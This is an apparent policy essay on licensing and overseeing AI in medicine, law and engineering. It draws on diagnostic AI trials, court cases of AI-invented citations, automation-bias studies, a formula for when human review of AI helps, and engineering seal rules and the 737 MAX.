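A larger study by Andrew Bean and colleagues is more relevant to practice. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always follow good suggestions. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these problems, so testing one AI system by having it talk to another may not be enough.

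The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has not mentioned. Their higher exam scores are not evidence of this, because the exam does not test that skill.

Exams also miss rare faults. Suppose a system always mishandles a drug combination that occurs in one in 2,000 prescription renewals. An exam with 300 realistic renewals would have an 86% chance of not including that combination. If the system then handled a million renewals, about 500 patients would get the wrong answer. A doctor with the same gap in knowledge might see a handful of such patients in a career.

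A regulator could test an AI system more thoroughly than any human candidate, because the exam need not be limited to 300 questions. It could give the system 100,000 cases, deliberately include rare drug combinations, and change one detail at a time to see whether the answer changes when it should. The exam is still useful for rejecting weak systems cheaply, but a pass should lead to a trial with patients, not directly to a licence.

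### Trials, outcomes and updates

Doctors work under supervision after their exams before they practice independently. A trial would give AI a similar supervised stage, but it would need many patients. Suppose doctors make a serious mistake in one prescription renewal in 200. To be reasonably sure that an AI system's rate was no worse than one in 133, researchers would need to compare about 12,500 renewals by the AI with as many by doctors. A busy service could reach that number within the Cicero bill's two years, but a service with a tight limit on patients might not. Testing for rarer mistakes, or testing each drug separately, would require far more renewals.

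The comparison also has to include what happened to patients afterwards. The Cicero bill would require companies to report serious harm and near misses, and to submit annual performance reports. But a company often does not know that a patient went to hospital, and one that does know has a reason to blame something else. The state could match the company's patient list with hospital and death records and publish the results. This would provide some of the independent measurement that Bihorac wants a licence to depend on.

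Measuring AI against human practice could become harder as AI does more of the work. If AI systems handled nearly all renewals, few doctors would still do them, and those who did would mostly see unusual patients. A regulator would need to keep some doctors doing ordinary cases for comparison, or set a fixed limit on harm. A fixed limit might be better anyway, because doctors often do renewals in a hurry, which makes matching the average doctor a low standard.

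Updates are a more immediate problem for licences, as they are for drug-style approval. The Cicero bill lets the director suspend a licence if a model's safety gets worse, but it does not expressly require a new test before an updated model treats patients.

The bill requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, so that officials can work out how it reached a decision. This is a good idea, but the bill makes a large exception for parts the company cannot access, and it gives general-purpose language models as an example. Many start-ups build on models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may keep their own instructions to the model but not the model that made the decision. A state could close this gap by licensing only services whose model supplier agrees to give notice of changes and keep old versions available.

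A new test does not have to repeat the whole trial. The company could run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 past cases and have doctors examine every case where the answers differed. If the new version corrected 40 mistakes and introduced 10, it would be better on average, but the regulator would want to know whether the patients affected by the new mistakes had anything in common. The new version could then run on live cases for a few weeks without affecting care, and after that handle a small share of patients. An independent body should keep some of the test cases secret, or companies will eventually tune their systems to pass. Small changes need testing too, because one new line of instructions can alter a system's behaviour as much as replacing the model can.

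### How to discipline software

Under the Cicero bill, the director could reprimand or fine a company, put it on probation, or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence. The company could challenge the decision in court. These penalties closely resemble those for doctors, but most of them operate differently when software does the work.

Suspending an AI service has a much larger effect than suspending one doctor, because every copy stops at once. This protects all its patients from a fault that only some of them may have met, but it also cuts them all off from care. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a service if 100,000 people without a doctor relied on it for their tablets. The bill's requirement for a plan to transfer records would help, but records are of little use if nobody is available to take the patients. The plan should also name doctors or a rival service with enough capacity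 to take over renewals for a month or two.

Restoring the last version that worked properly would often be a better first step than retraining, which is the nearest equivalent of sending a doctor on a course. Restoring it could take minutes, whereas retraining could take weeks and cause new mistakes. The company should have to pass the test for updates before putting a retrained system back into use.

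A fine can influence the people who decide how much a company spends on testing, but only if it exceeds what the company saved by skipping the tests. The bill leaves the amount of its civil penalty blank for each state to fill in, so the fine for the same fault might be trivial to a company in one state and ruinous in another.

The director would impose these penalties, and no profession would control them. But the bill holds companies to the standard of care of a prudent human in the same or a similar specialty, so the director would still need practitioners to explain what such a person would have done. Doctors would no longer judge these cases, but they would keep some influence as expert witnesses.

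The bill also requires companies whose AI acts on patients' cases to appoint a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees safety. Under the bill, holding the post does not by itself make the doctor liable for what the AI does. Bihorac describes this protection more broadly, writing that the doctor is shielded from the AI's decisions, but a medical director who ignored warnings of a dangerous fault might still be at risk. It is unclear whether the medical board could act, because of the clause that keeps other boards away from licensed AI services.

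States that adopt the bill could settle this by making the medical director personally responsible for approving each update, investigating serious harm and stopping the system when it is unsafe. The medical board could discipline the director for neglecting these duties, but not for individual mistakes that even a careful doctor could not have prevented. The company would have to give the director the power to stop the system without asking its executives, and would have to report to the state if it dismissed a director who had used that power.

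## Whether professionals can check AI's work

The American Medical Association wants doctors to be able to override AI, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority holds English solicitors accountable for whatever their software writes. Most professional bodies have adopted some version of the rule that a licensed person must check the AI's work. The rule lets a profession accept AI without changing how it licenses or disciplines anyone, because a licensed person is still responsible for every mistake. But it protects clients only if professionals do the checks and the checks improve the result. The best evidence on these two questions comes from court records and medical experiments, respectively.

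### Invented citations in court

The duty to verify AI's work first drew wide attention in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

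The programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, he called this naive (Willison, 2025).

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two such cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that serious misuse could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. They also said that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of firms and chambers had to take practical steps.

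Invented citations have continued to appear in English courts. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 less than eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around the end of May 2025. The database had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). It grew by about 110 cases a month in the first period and 150 in the second.

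Sanctions have not stopped the errors, but they may have reduced the number of errors per document. Many more people now use AI to write court papers, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. The database also includes people who represent themselves, whom no professional body can discipline.

The origin of a false citation can be uncertain too. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted checking too little but denied that generative AI had written that section, and the court did not decide where the cases had come from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a commercial tracker still listed the matter as an AI incident. The court removed the false citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The court was right not to make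 the result depend on whether AI was used, since a lawyer must verify a citation wherever it came from.

Penalties are often modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse, then fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they are right about the law. This is fair to their clients, who did not invent the citations, but it also gives lawyers less reason to avoid the mistake.

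Courts could rely less on punishment if they made checking part of filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers who use specialist research tools would still need to check their work. The same review cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

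Checking whether a case exists is about the easiest check a professional has to do, because the lawyer only has to look it up in a database. At two minutes each, 30 citations take an hour, and software can do most of the work. Charlotin has built a tool for this. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented decisions as well as the fabricated ones, so the lawyers in that case failed at this too.

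A diagnosis or a decision to settle a lawsuit is even harder to check. Professionals can't look up the right answer in a register, and the outcome may not reveal it for years, if ever. The court cases show that some professionals skip even easy checks, but they don't show how well conscientious professionals carry out difficult ones.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system against doctors

AI now makes better diagnoses than many doctors do, at least in tests, which is one reason to doubt that doctors can check its diagnoses. The best-known recent comparison is Microsoft's test of its Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in *Science* in October 2026.

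The test was more realistic than a medical exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, this model invents a plausible result, so that a missing result does not give away which tests matter.

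Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of these scores and disagreed with five.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

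On the 304 cases, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The journal cases are exceptionally difficult, and a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft tested its own product against individual doctors rather than hospital teams, and simulated patients cannot show whether the AI would improve anyone's health. The emergency cases are more informative about ordinary medicine, and the AI did much better than doctors on those too. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

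Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

These scores don't directly measure how well a doctor can review an AI's answer. Recognising a good diagnosis may be easier than finding one, just as people can recognise a word they couldn't recall. But the scores do mean that when a generalist and MAI-DxO disagree about a hard case, the AI is usually more likely to be right. If doctors always replaced its diagnosis with their own, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%, so a useful reviewer has to know when to overrule the AI.

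### Doctors working with AI

Randomised trials have tested how well doctors combine their judgement with an AI's. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for the physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

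Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion first in one group and the doctor did in the other. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with ordinary resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

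Some specialists have worked well with AI. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with or without help from AMIE, a medical AI system. They judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, such as a feature not recorded in a heart scan. The cardiologists caught most of these, and those with AMIE made fewer errors overall than those without it. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so it does not show how much the cardiologists' review improved AMIE's work.

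*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) measured this kind of harm more precisely. Eight pathologists read the same lung samples with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 0.6% of readings, and they had adopted the AI's mistake in only a third of those. Improvements were more common. Pathologists can see the tissue for themselves, which may make it easier to reject a bad suggestion.

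Less experienced doctors may gain the most from AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that the models' suggested diagnoses helped junior doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. This is useful to a small hospital without a specialist, but a junior doctor who needs AI to reach a diagnosis is poorly placed to check the AI's suggestions.

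There is less evidence about lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. The students worked faster with AI, but those who used a general-purpose reasoning model handed in more invented material. They had a chance to catch this material but missed some of it.

In these trials, doctors often did better with AI than without it, which is a good reason to give it to them. But a rule that a doctor must review every AI decision is justified only if the AI does better with a doctor than alone, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

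### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

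Other experiments have found smaller effects in the same direction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who chose treatments with the help of an inaccurate AI. Their accuracy was 62% alone and 50% with the AI. Accuracy rose to 55% when the AI withheld low-confidence answers, but the clinicians then missed more problems that needed treatment.

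Explanations have so far been a disappointing remedy, although they give the reviewer something to check. In a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed which parts of the image had led to its conclusion.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a similar problem with citations, which mostly made physicians more trusting of a language model's advice, whether or not it was correct. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with the model. Those who had been wrong accepted the model's correct advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Those who had been right rejected its incorrect advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

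Professionals may also be worst at checking AI's work on the cases where checking is most needed. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI that gave good advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did worse on complex cases. Physicians also struggled with those cases, choosing the best treatment only 47.1% of the time without advice. This overlap matters because review works best when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

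Doctors may do better in practice than in these trials. Dratsch's imaginary system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a hospital would probably stop using a tool that bad. Most trials also give the doctor and the AI the same written description, whereas a doctor in a clinic may know that the patient drinks more than they admit, or notice that they are short of breath. This information lets the doctor catch mistakes that nobody could find in the text.

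### When review makes results worse

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *x* of its errors and spoils a share *y* of its correct answers. After the review, the probability of a right answer is:

*a* + *x*(1 − *a*) − *ya*

The middle term is the reviewer's gain and the last is the loss. Review raises accuracy only if the gain is larger, so that:

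*x*/*y* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At MAI-DxO's 83% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, so the reviewer must be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the figure rises to 19, because the AI then gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when the same reviewer checks each AI's answers. The reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the correct ones wrong.

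| | AI right 83% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 170 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 68 | 20 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | About 42 | About 48 |
| Accuracy after review | About 86% | About 92% |

With the same skill, the reviewer improves the weaker AI's work but makes the stronger AI's work worse. A rule requiring human review can therefore be right when a profession adopts it and harmful a few years later, once AI has improved.

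Dratsch's results allow a rough calculation for real radiologists. The share of cases they rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion is *x*, and the share they rated wrongly despite a correct suggestion is *y*.

| Radiologists | *x* | *y* | *x*/*y* | AI accuracy above which their review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | About 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | About 57% |
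| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | About 72% |

In this experiment, only very experienced radiologists would have improved on an AI that was right 70% of the time, and only slightly. These figures probably understate how well radiologists do in general, because experts often disagree about ratings on this scale, so some of the "spoiled" answers may have been reasonable.

The 46 physicians in the citation study did better. Overall, those who were initially wrong rejected the model's correct advice 35.7% of the time, and those who were initially right rejected its incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. If doctors are no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong, this makes *x* about 46% and *y* about 10%, a ratio of 4.4. At that ratio, doctors' checking would improve an AI that is right up to about 81% of the time, but not one as accurate as MAI-DxO was on the hard cases.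 If doctors and the AI tend to fail on the same questions, as in the sepsis study, the true limit is lower.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which may undervalue reviewers. If the errors they correct are, on average, five times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the ratio needed at 95% falls from 19 to 3.8. Preventing one fatal drug combination may justify many unnecessary blood tests. The harm from a mistaken objection also depends on what the reviewer can do. In Utah's phased physician review, the doctor often asked for more information, so a needless objection may only have delayed the renewal.

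Professions could also improve review by letting a reviewer overrule the AI only if a second reviewer agrees. If two doctors' judgements are independent, pairs of the reviewers in the first table would correct 16% of the AI's errors and spoil only 0.25% of its correct answers. With the stronger AI, accuracy would rise from 95% to about 95.6%, instead of falling to 92%. The benefit would be smaller with real doctors because they share training and blind spots, but a second opinion is worth having if a lone reviewer's objections are often wrong.

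Another option is to review only the cases in which the AI is least reliable. Suppose it is right 95% of the time overall but can flag a fifth of cases in which it is right only 80% of the time. A reviewer of those cases needs a ratio of four rather than 19. The same reviewer would correct 16 errors and spoil eight correct answers per 1,000 cases, which again raises accuracy to almost 96%. This depends on the AI flagging the right cases, so somebody should also check a random sample of those it did not flag, much as solicitors can sample the work of an AI law firm.

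A professional body that requires review should therefore measure *x* and *y*. It could do this by inserting cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work, some with a correct AI recommendation and some with a wrong one. This would cost little compared with a clinical trial, but reviewers' employers and the AI's vendor might dislike the results.

### Skills that professionals stop using

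Working with AI may also change reviewers' skills. In medicine, the most direct evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This fall of six percentage points is large, although the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

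The study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to use AI, so the decline may have another cause, such as later patients having fewer adenomas or doctors being busier. It also measured only examinations without AI. If the system is always available, a patient should care more about how well the doctor and AI do together. But the loss is serious for a reviewer, since someone who finds fewer growths alone will probably notice fewer that the AI has missed. In the formula, *x* falls while a better AI raises the ratio that the reviewer needs.

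Hospitals could test whether the loss is real by turning the AI off for randomly chosen sessions and recording detection rates. These sessions would also give doctors practice, although the patients might get a slightly worse examination. Using recorded colonoscopies would avoid that problem, but watching a video exercises only part of the skill.

### Fewer juniors to become reviewers

Experienced professionals at least had the skill before they started to rely on AI. Their successors may never acquire it, because the work AI does best is often the work juniors learn from. A trainee solicitor who spends two years reading contracts learns which clauses cause trouble. If software reads the contracts, the firm gets its answer faster but the trainee misses much of that experience.

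Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, describes expertise as a shared resource, like a common pasture. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries and can still recruit experienced people whom other employers trained. One employer doing this has little effect on the supply of experts, but if most do it, the supply eventually shrinks. Lovett points out that in the past no one had to plan for training experts, because it was a by-product of employers hiring juniors to do junior work.

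The shortage would appear late. People who trained before 2020 will still be reviewing AI's work in the 2030s, so an employer may see no problem for a decade or more. Training replacements would then take many years.

According to Lovett, almost anyone can learn to notice when an answer contradicts itself or looks implausible, but finding the error in an answer that looks right takes knowledge of the subject. People mostly build that knowledge by struggling with problems themselves, and practising with AI may not provide it. In an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues that Lovett cites, participants performed better on a task with AI, but the advantage disappeared when they worked without it.

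Noticing an error may not be enough either. Lovett also cites a study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which 80.7% of participants detected errors in an AI's recommendations, yet participants kept following its bad advice. Junior professionals usually learn to challenge an authority by watching seniors do it, and they will have fewer chances to see this if the senior's job is to approve a machine's output.

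Early employment figures are consistent with Lovett's argument. Using American payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16%, relative to less exposed work, between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the same occupations grew by over 8%. But many of these occupations are outside the licensed professions, and a Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings or hours during the first two years of generative AI. Lovett presents the wider loss of expertise as a prediction.

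Even a lasting fall in hiring would shrink a profession slowly. If careers last 35 years and the number of entrants drops by 16%, the profession will be only about 9% smaller after 20 years. The greater danger is that the juniors who are hired learn less. This would be hard to see in employment figures, because these juniors would hold the same titles as their predecessors and, with AI, might produce better work.

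Licensing requirements give professional training some protection from automation. Medicine requires years of supervised practice, so a hospital cannot replace its trainees with software and still have specialists later. Law is more exposed, because much of a junior lawyer's research and drafting is easy to automate. But requiring two years of training guarantees little if trainees spend them approving AI drafts. Licensing boards could require a minimum number of cases in which the trainee reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's, then explains any difference to a supervisor. This would take longer than accepting the AI's answer, so boards would have to apply the rule to every employer to avoid putting those that train people properly at a disadvantage.

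The loss would affect standard-setting later. The people who write clinical guidelines, sit on disciplinary tribunals and testify about the standard of care are mostly senior practitioners who learned by doing the work. If their successors have mainly watched AI do it, they may define good practice as whatever the leading system recommends, and a fault the system has always had could become part of the standard. If regulators keep some doctors on ordinary cases as a comparison for AI, those doctors could also help write the standards. Other professions could set up similar groups while many of their members can still do the work unaided.

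## Engineers and unlicensed software work

Engineering is the licensed profession closest to AI development, but it has the weakest claim to authority over it. Doctors and lawyers can object when a chatbot does work that the law reserves for them, but engineers usually cannot, because American states let companies design and sell software without employing a licensed engineer. Some engineers tried to bring software development into the profession but failed, partly because software developers saw little reason to join.

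### Responsible charge and the seal

Before officials approve the drawings for a town's footbridge, a licensed professional engineer has to stamp them with a seal that bears the engineer's name. The engineer is then responsible for the design and can lose the licence if the work was careless. Unlicensed employees may still do most of the calculations. The *Texas Engineering Practice Act*, for example, exempts an engineer's subordinates from licensing as long as they are not in responsible charge of the design.

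Responsible charge means that the licensed engineer personally directs the work and is accountable for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, requires active involvement "from conception to completion". Under its definition, quoted in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough. The footbridge engineer has to help decide how large a crowd the bridge must hold and which soil tests to order. A later reviewer could check the arithmetic on the finished drawings without learning that nobody had tested the soil under one end of the bridge.

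This rule is stricter than the duty many doctors and lawyers now have to review AI's work, because a reviewer can get involved after the AI has reached its answer. But the rule applies to only a small part of engineering.

### The industrial exemption

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a school explosion in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private industry. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, industry had asked for the change because it considered the licensing requirement unnecessarily restrictive.

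Under this industrial exemption, employees can design their own company's products without a licence, provided they do not offer engineering services to the public. The Texas statute expressly includes software and semiconductors as products. An engineer therefore needs a licence to design a public bridge, but not to design a car's brakes or train an AI model for an employer. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* lists exemptions of varying breadth in 53 states and territories.

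There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A town hires an engineer because it cannot judge a bridge design itself, whereas a manufacturer employs many engineers, tests its products and may have to pay if they injure someone. Federal agencies also regulate cars, aircraft and medical devices directly. The case is weaker for general-purpose AI, which can be sold in the United States without the kind of approval that a drug needs from the FDA.

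Engineers disagree about the exemption. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for states to abolish it, arguing that someone in the chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. NSPE's members would also benefit, since more jobs would require their licences. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption but was willing to reconsider if states made it easier to use a licence across state lines.

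The Texas board can override the exemption by requiring a licensed engineer to design and seal certain manufactured products if this is necessary for public safety. Since the statute treats software as a product, the board could arguably apply such a rule to an AI system that controls a water treatment plant. Software companies would probably challenge the rule in court.

### How software stayed outside

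In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a discipline it would license. It asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help decide what an exam should test. The two had worked together since 1993 on the usual foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics, a curriculum and an agreed body of knowledge.

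ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was "premature" and would not make software more reliable. According to the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, the council withdrew from the joint committee in June 2000 because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to the Texas plan. The council feared that the public would take a licence as a promise of dependable software, which nobody knew how to guarantee. The magazine's *Not Now, Not Like This* noted that a structural engineer can check a design against a building code, but that no such code existed for programs.

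An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found more practical problems, which the two described in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Candidates would first have to pass a general engineering exam that covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, leaving less time to study computing. Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing exam, and most states issued licences for life. The exams had become entirely multiple choice after candidates legally challenged subjective marking, and the task force doubted that such questions could test whether someone can build safe software.

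The exemption was a larger problem, because nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would not need a licence. Texas would mostly have licensed independent consultants, while the programmers of pacemakers and aircraft remained unlicensed. This was a good reason to doubt the Texas plan, but it is at least as strong an argument against the exemption as against licensing.

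ACM had technical motives, but some council members also suspected that engineering bodies saw software as a source of fees and wanted to control it. This was a dispute over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, except that the established profession was trying to extend its claim to people who could ignore it.

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two professors at the Houston university reported that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect" in Texas, good or bad. No student had asked them about it, though the university did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

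Supporters tried again with a national exam. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state licensing boards had written in support of it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams, first offered the software exam in 2013. The first five sittings had 81 candidates in total, and only 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped the software exam after April 2019.

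IEEE-USA blamed the low numbers partly on the general engineering exam, which many competent programmers had not studied for. But they would have studied subjects like thermodynamics if their living had depended on it. The exemption let them work without a licence, so getting one offered them little in return for the effort. According to Knight and Leveson, about 40% of civil engineers held a licence in 2001, compared with only 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers more often submit designs that need a seal.

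### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers can also use unlicensed engineers, but they face much stricter product regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether a design met its rules, but Boeing paid them.

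Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. According to the House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing still kept a design that relied on a single sensor.

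The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators had found signs of undue pressure in its own review a year earlier. A survey of perceptions cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, and the FAA's engineers also failed to understand how powerful MCAS had become. But the findings suggest that a formal duty to the public is not enough to protect an employee's judgement.

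Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers but tried to make the practice safer. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer appoints to act on the agency's behalf. The Act provides FAA advisers for these representatives, protects their right to contact the agency, and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical new features. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in MCAS.

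The law has not completely solved the problem. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first.

### An engineer who sealed AI's work

Where states do require a seal, engineers have to decide how much of the work AI can do. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered this question in Case 24-2, which involved an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

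The engineer checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The design received only a cursory review. The client then found that the design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board approved of how the engineer had checked the report, but objected to the engineer sharing the client's confidential information with the AI software without permission and leaving out technical citations. It ruled that sealing the design was unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although the board recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

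NSPE's rulings guide engineers, but only state boards can take away a licence. NSPE's reasoning follows two earlier cases. In one, its board allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software. In the other, it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem" and began offering design services in an unfamiliar field. Both cases treat software as a tool that cannot replace the engineer's judgement.

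Case 24-2 leaves unclear whether engineers must direct an AI's work throughout or can just check the result carefully. The board compared AI with an intern, whose work an engineer should direct, question and understand. But it accepted the report mainly because the engineer had checked it thoroughly afterwards, and under NSPE's own definition, later review is not enough for a design. To meet that definition, engineers will have to set the constraints before the AI starts and examine its main choices along the way. Under the board's reasoning about the report, a very careful final check might be enough. Directing the work throughout takes longer but is more likely to reveal that nobody ordered a soil test.

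The ruling also oversimplifies confidentiality when it treats entering a client's data into an "open-source" AI interface as close to publishing it. Open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer without sending data anywhere, whereas a closed commercial service may store everything it receives. The engineer needs to know where the data goes, whether or not the software is open-source.

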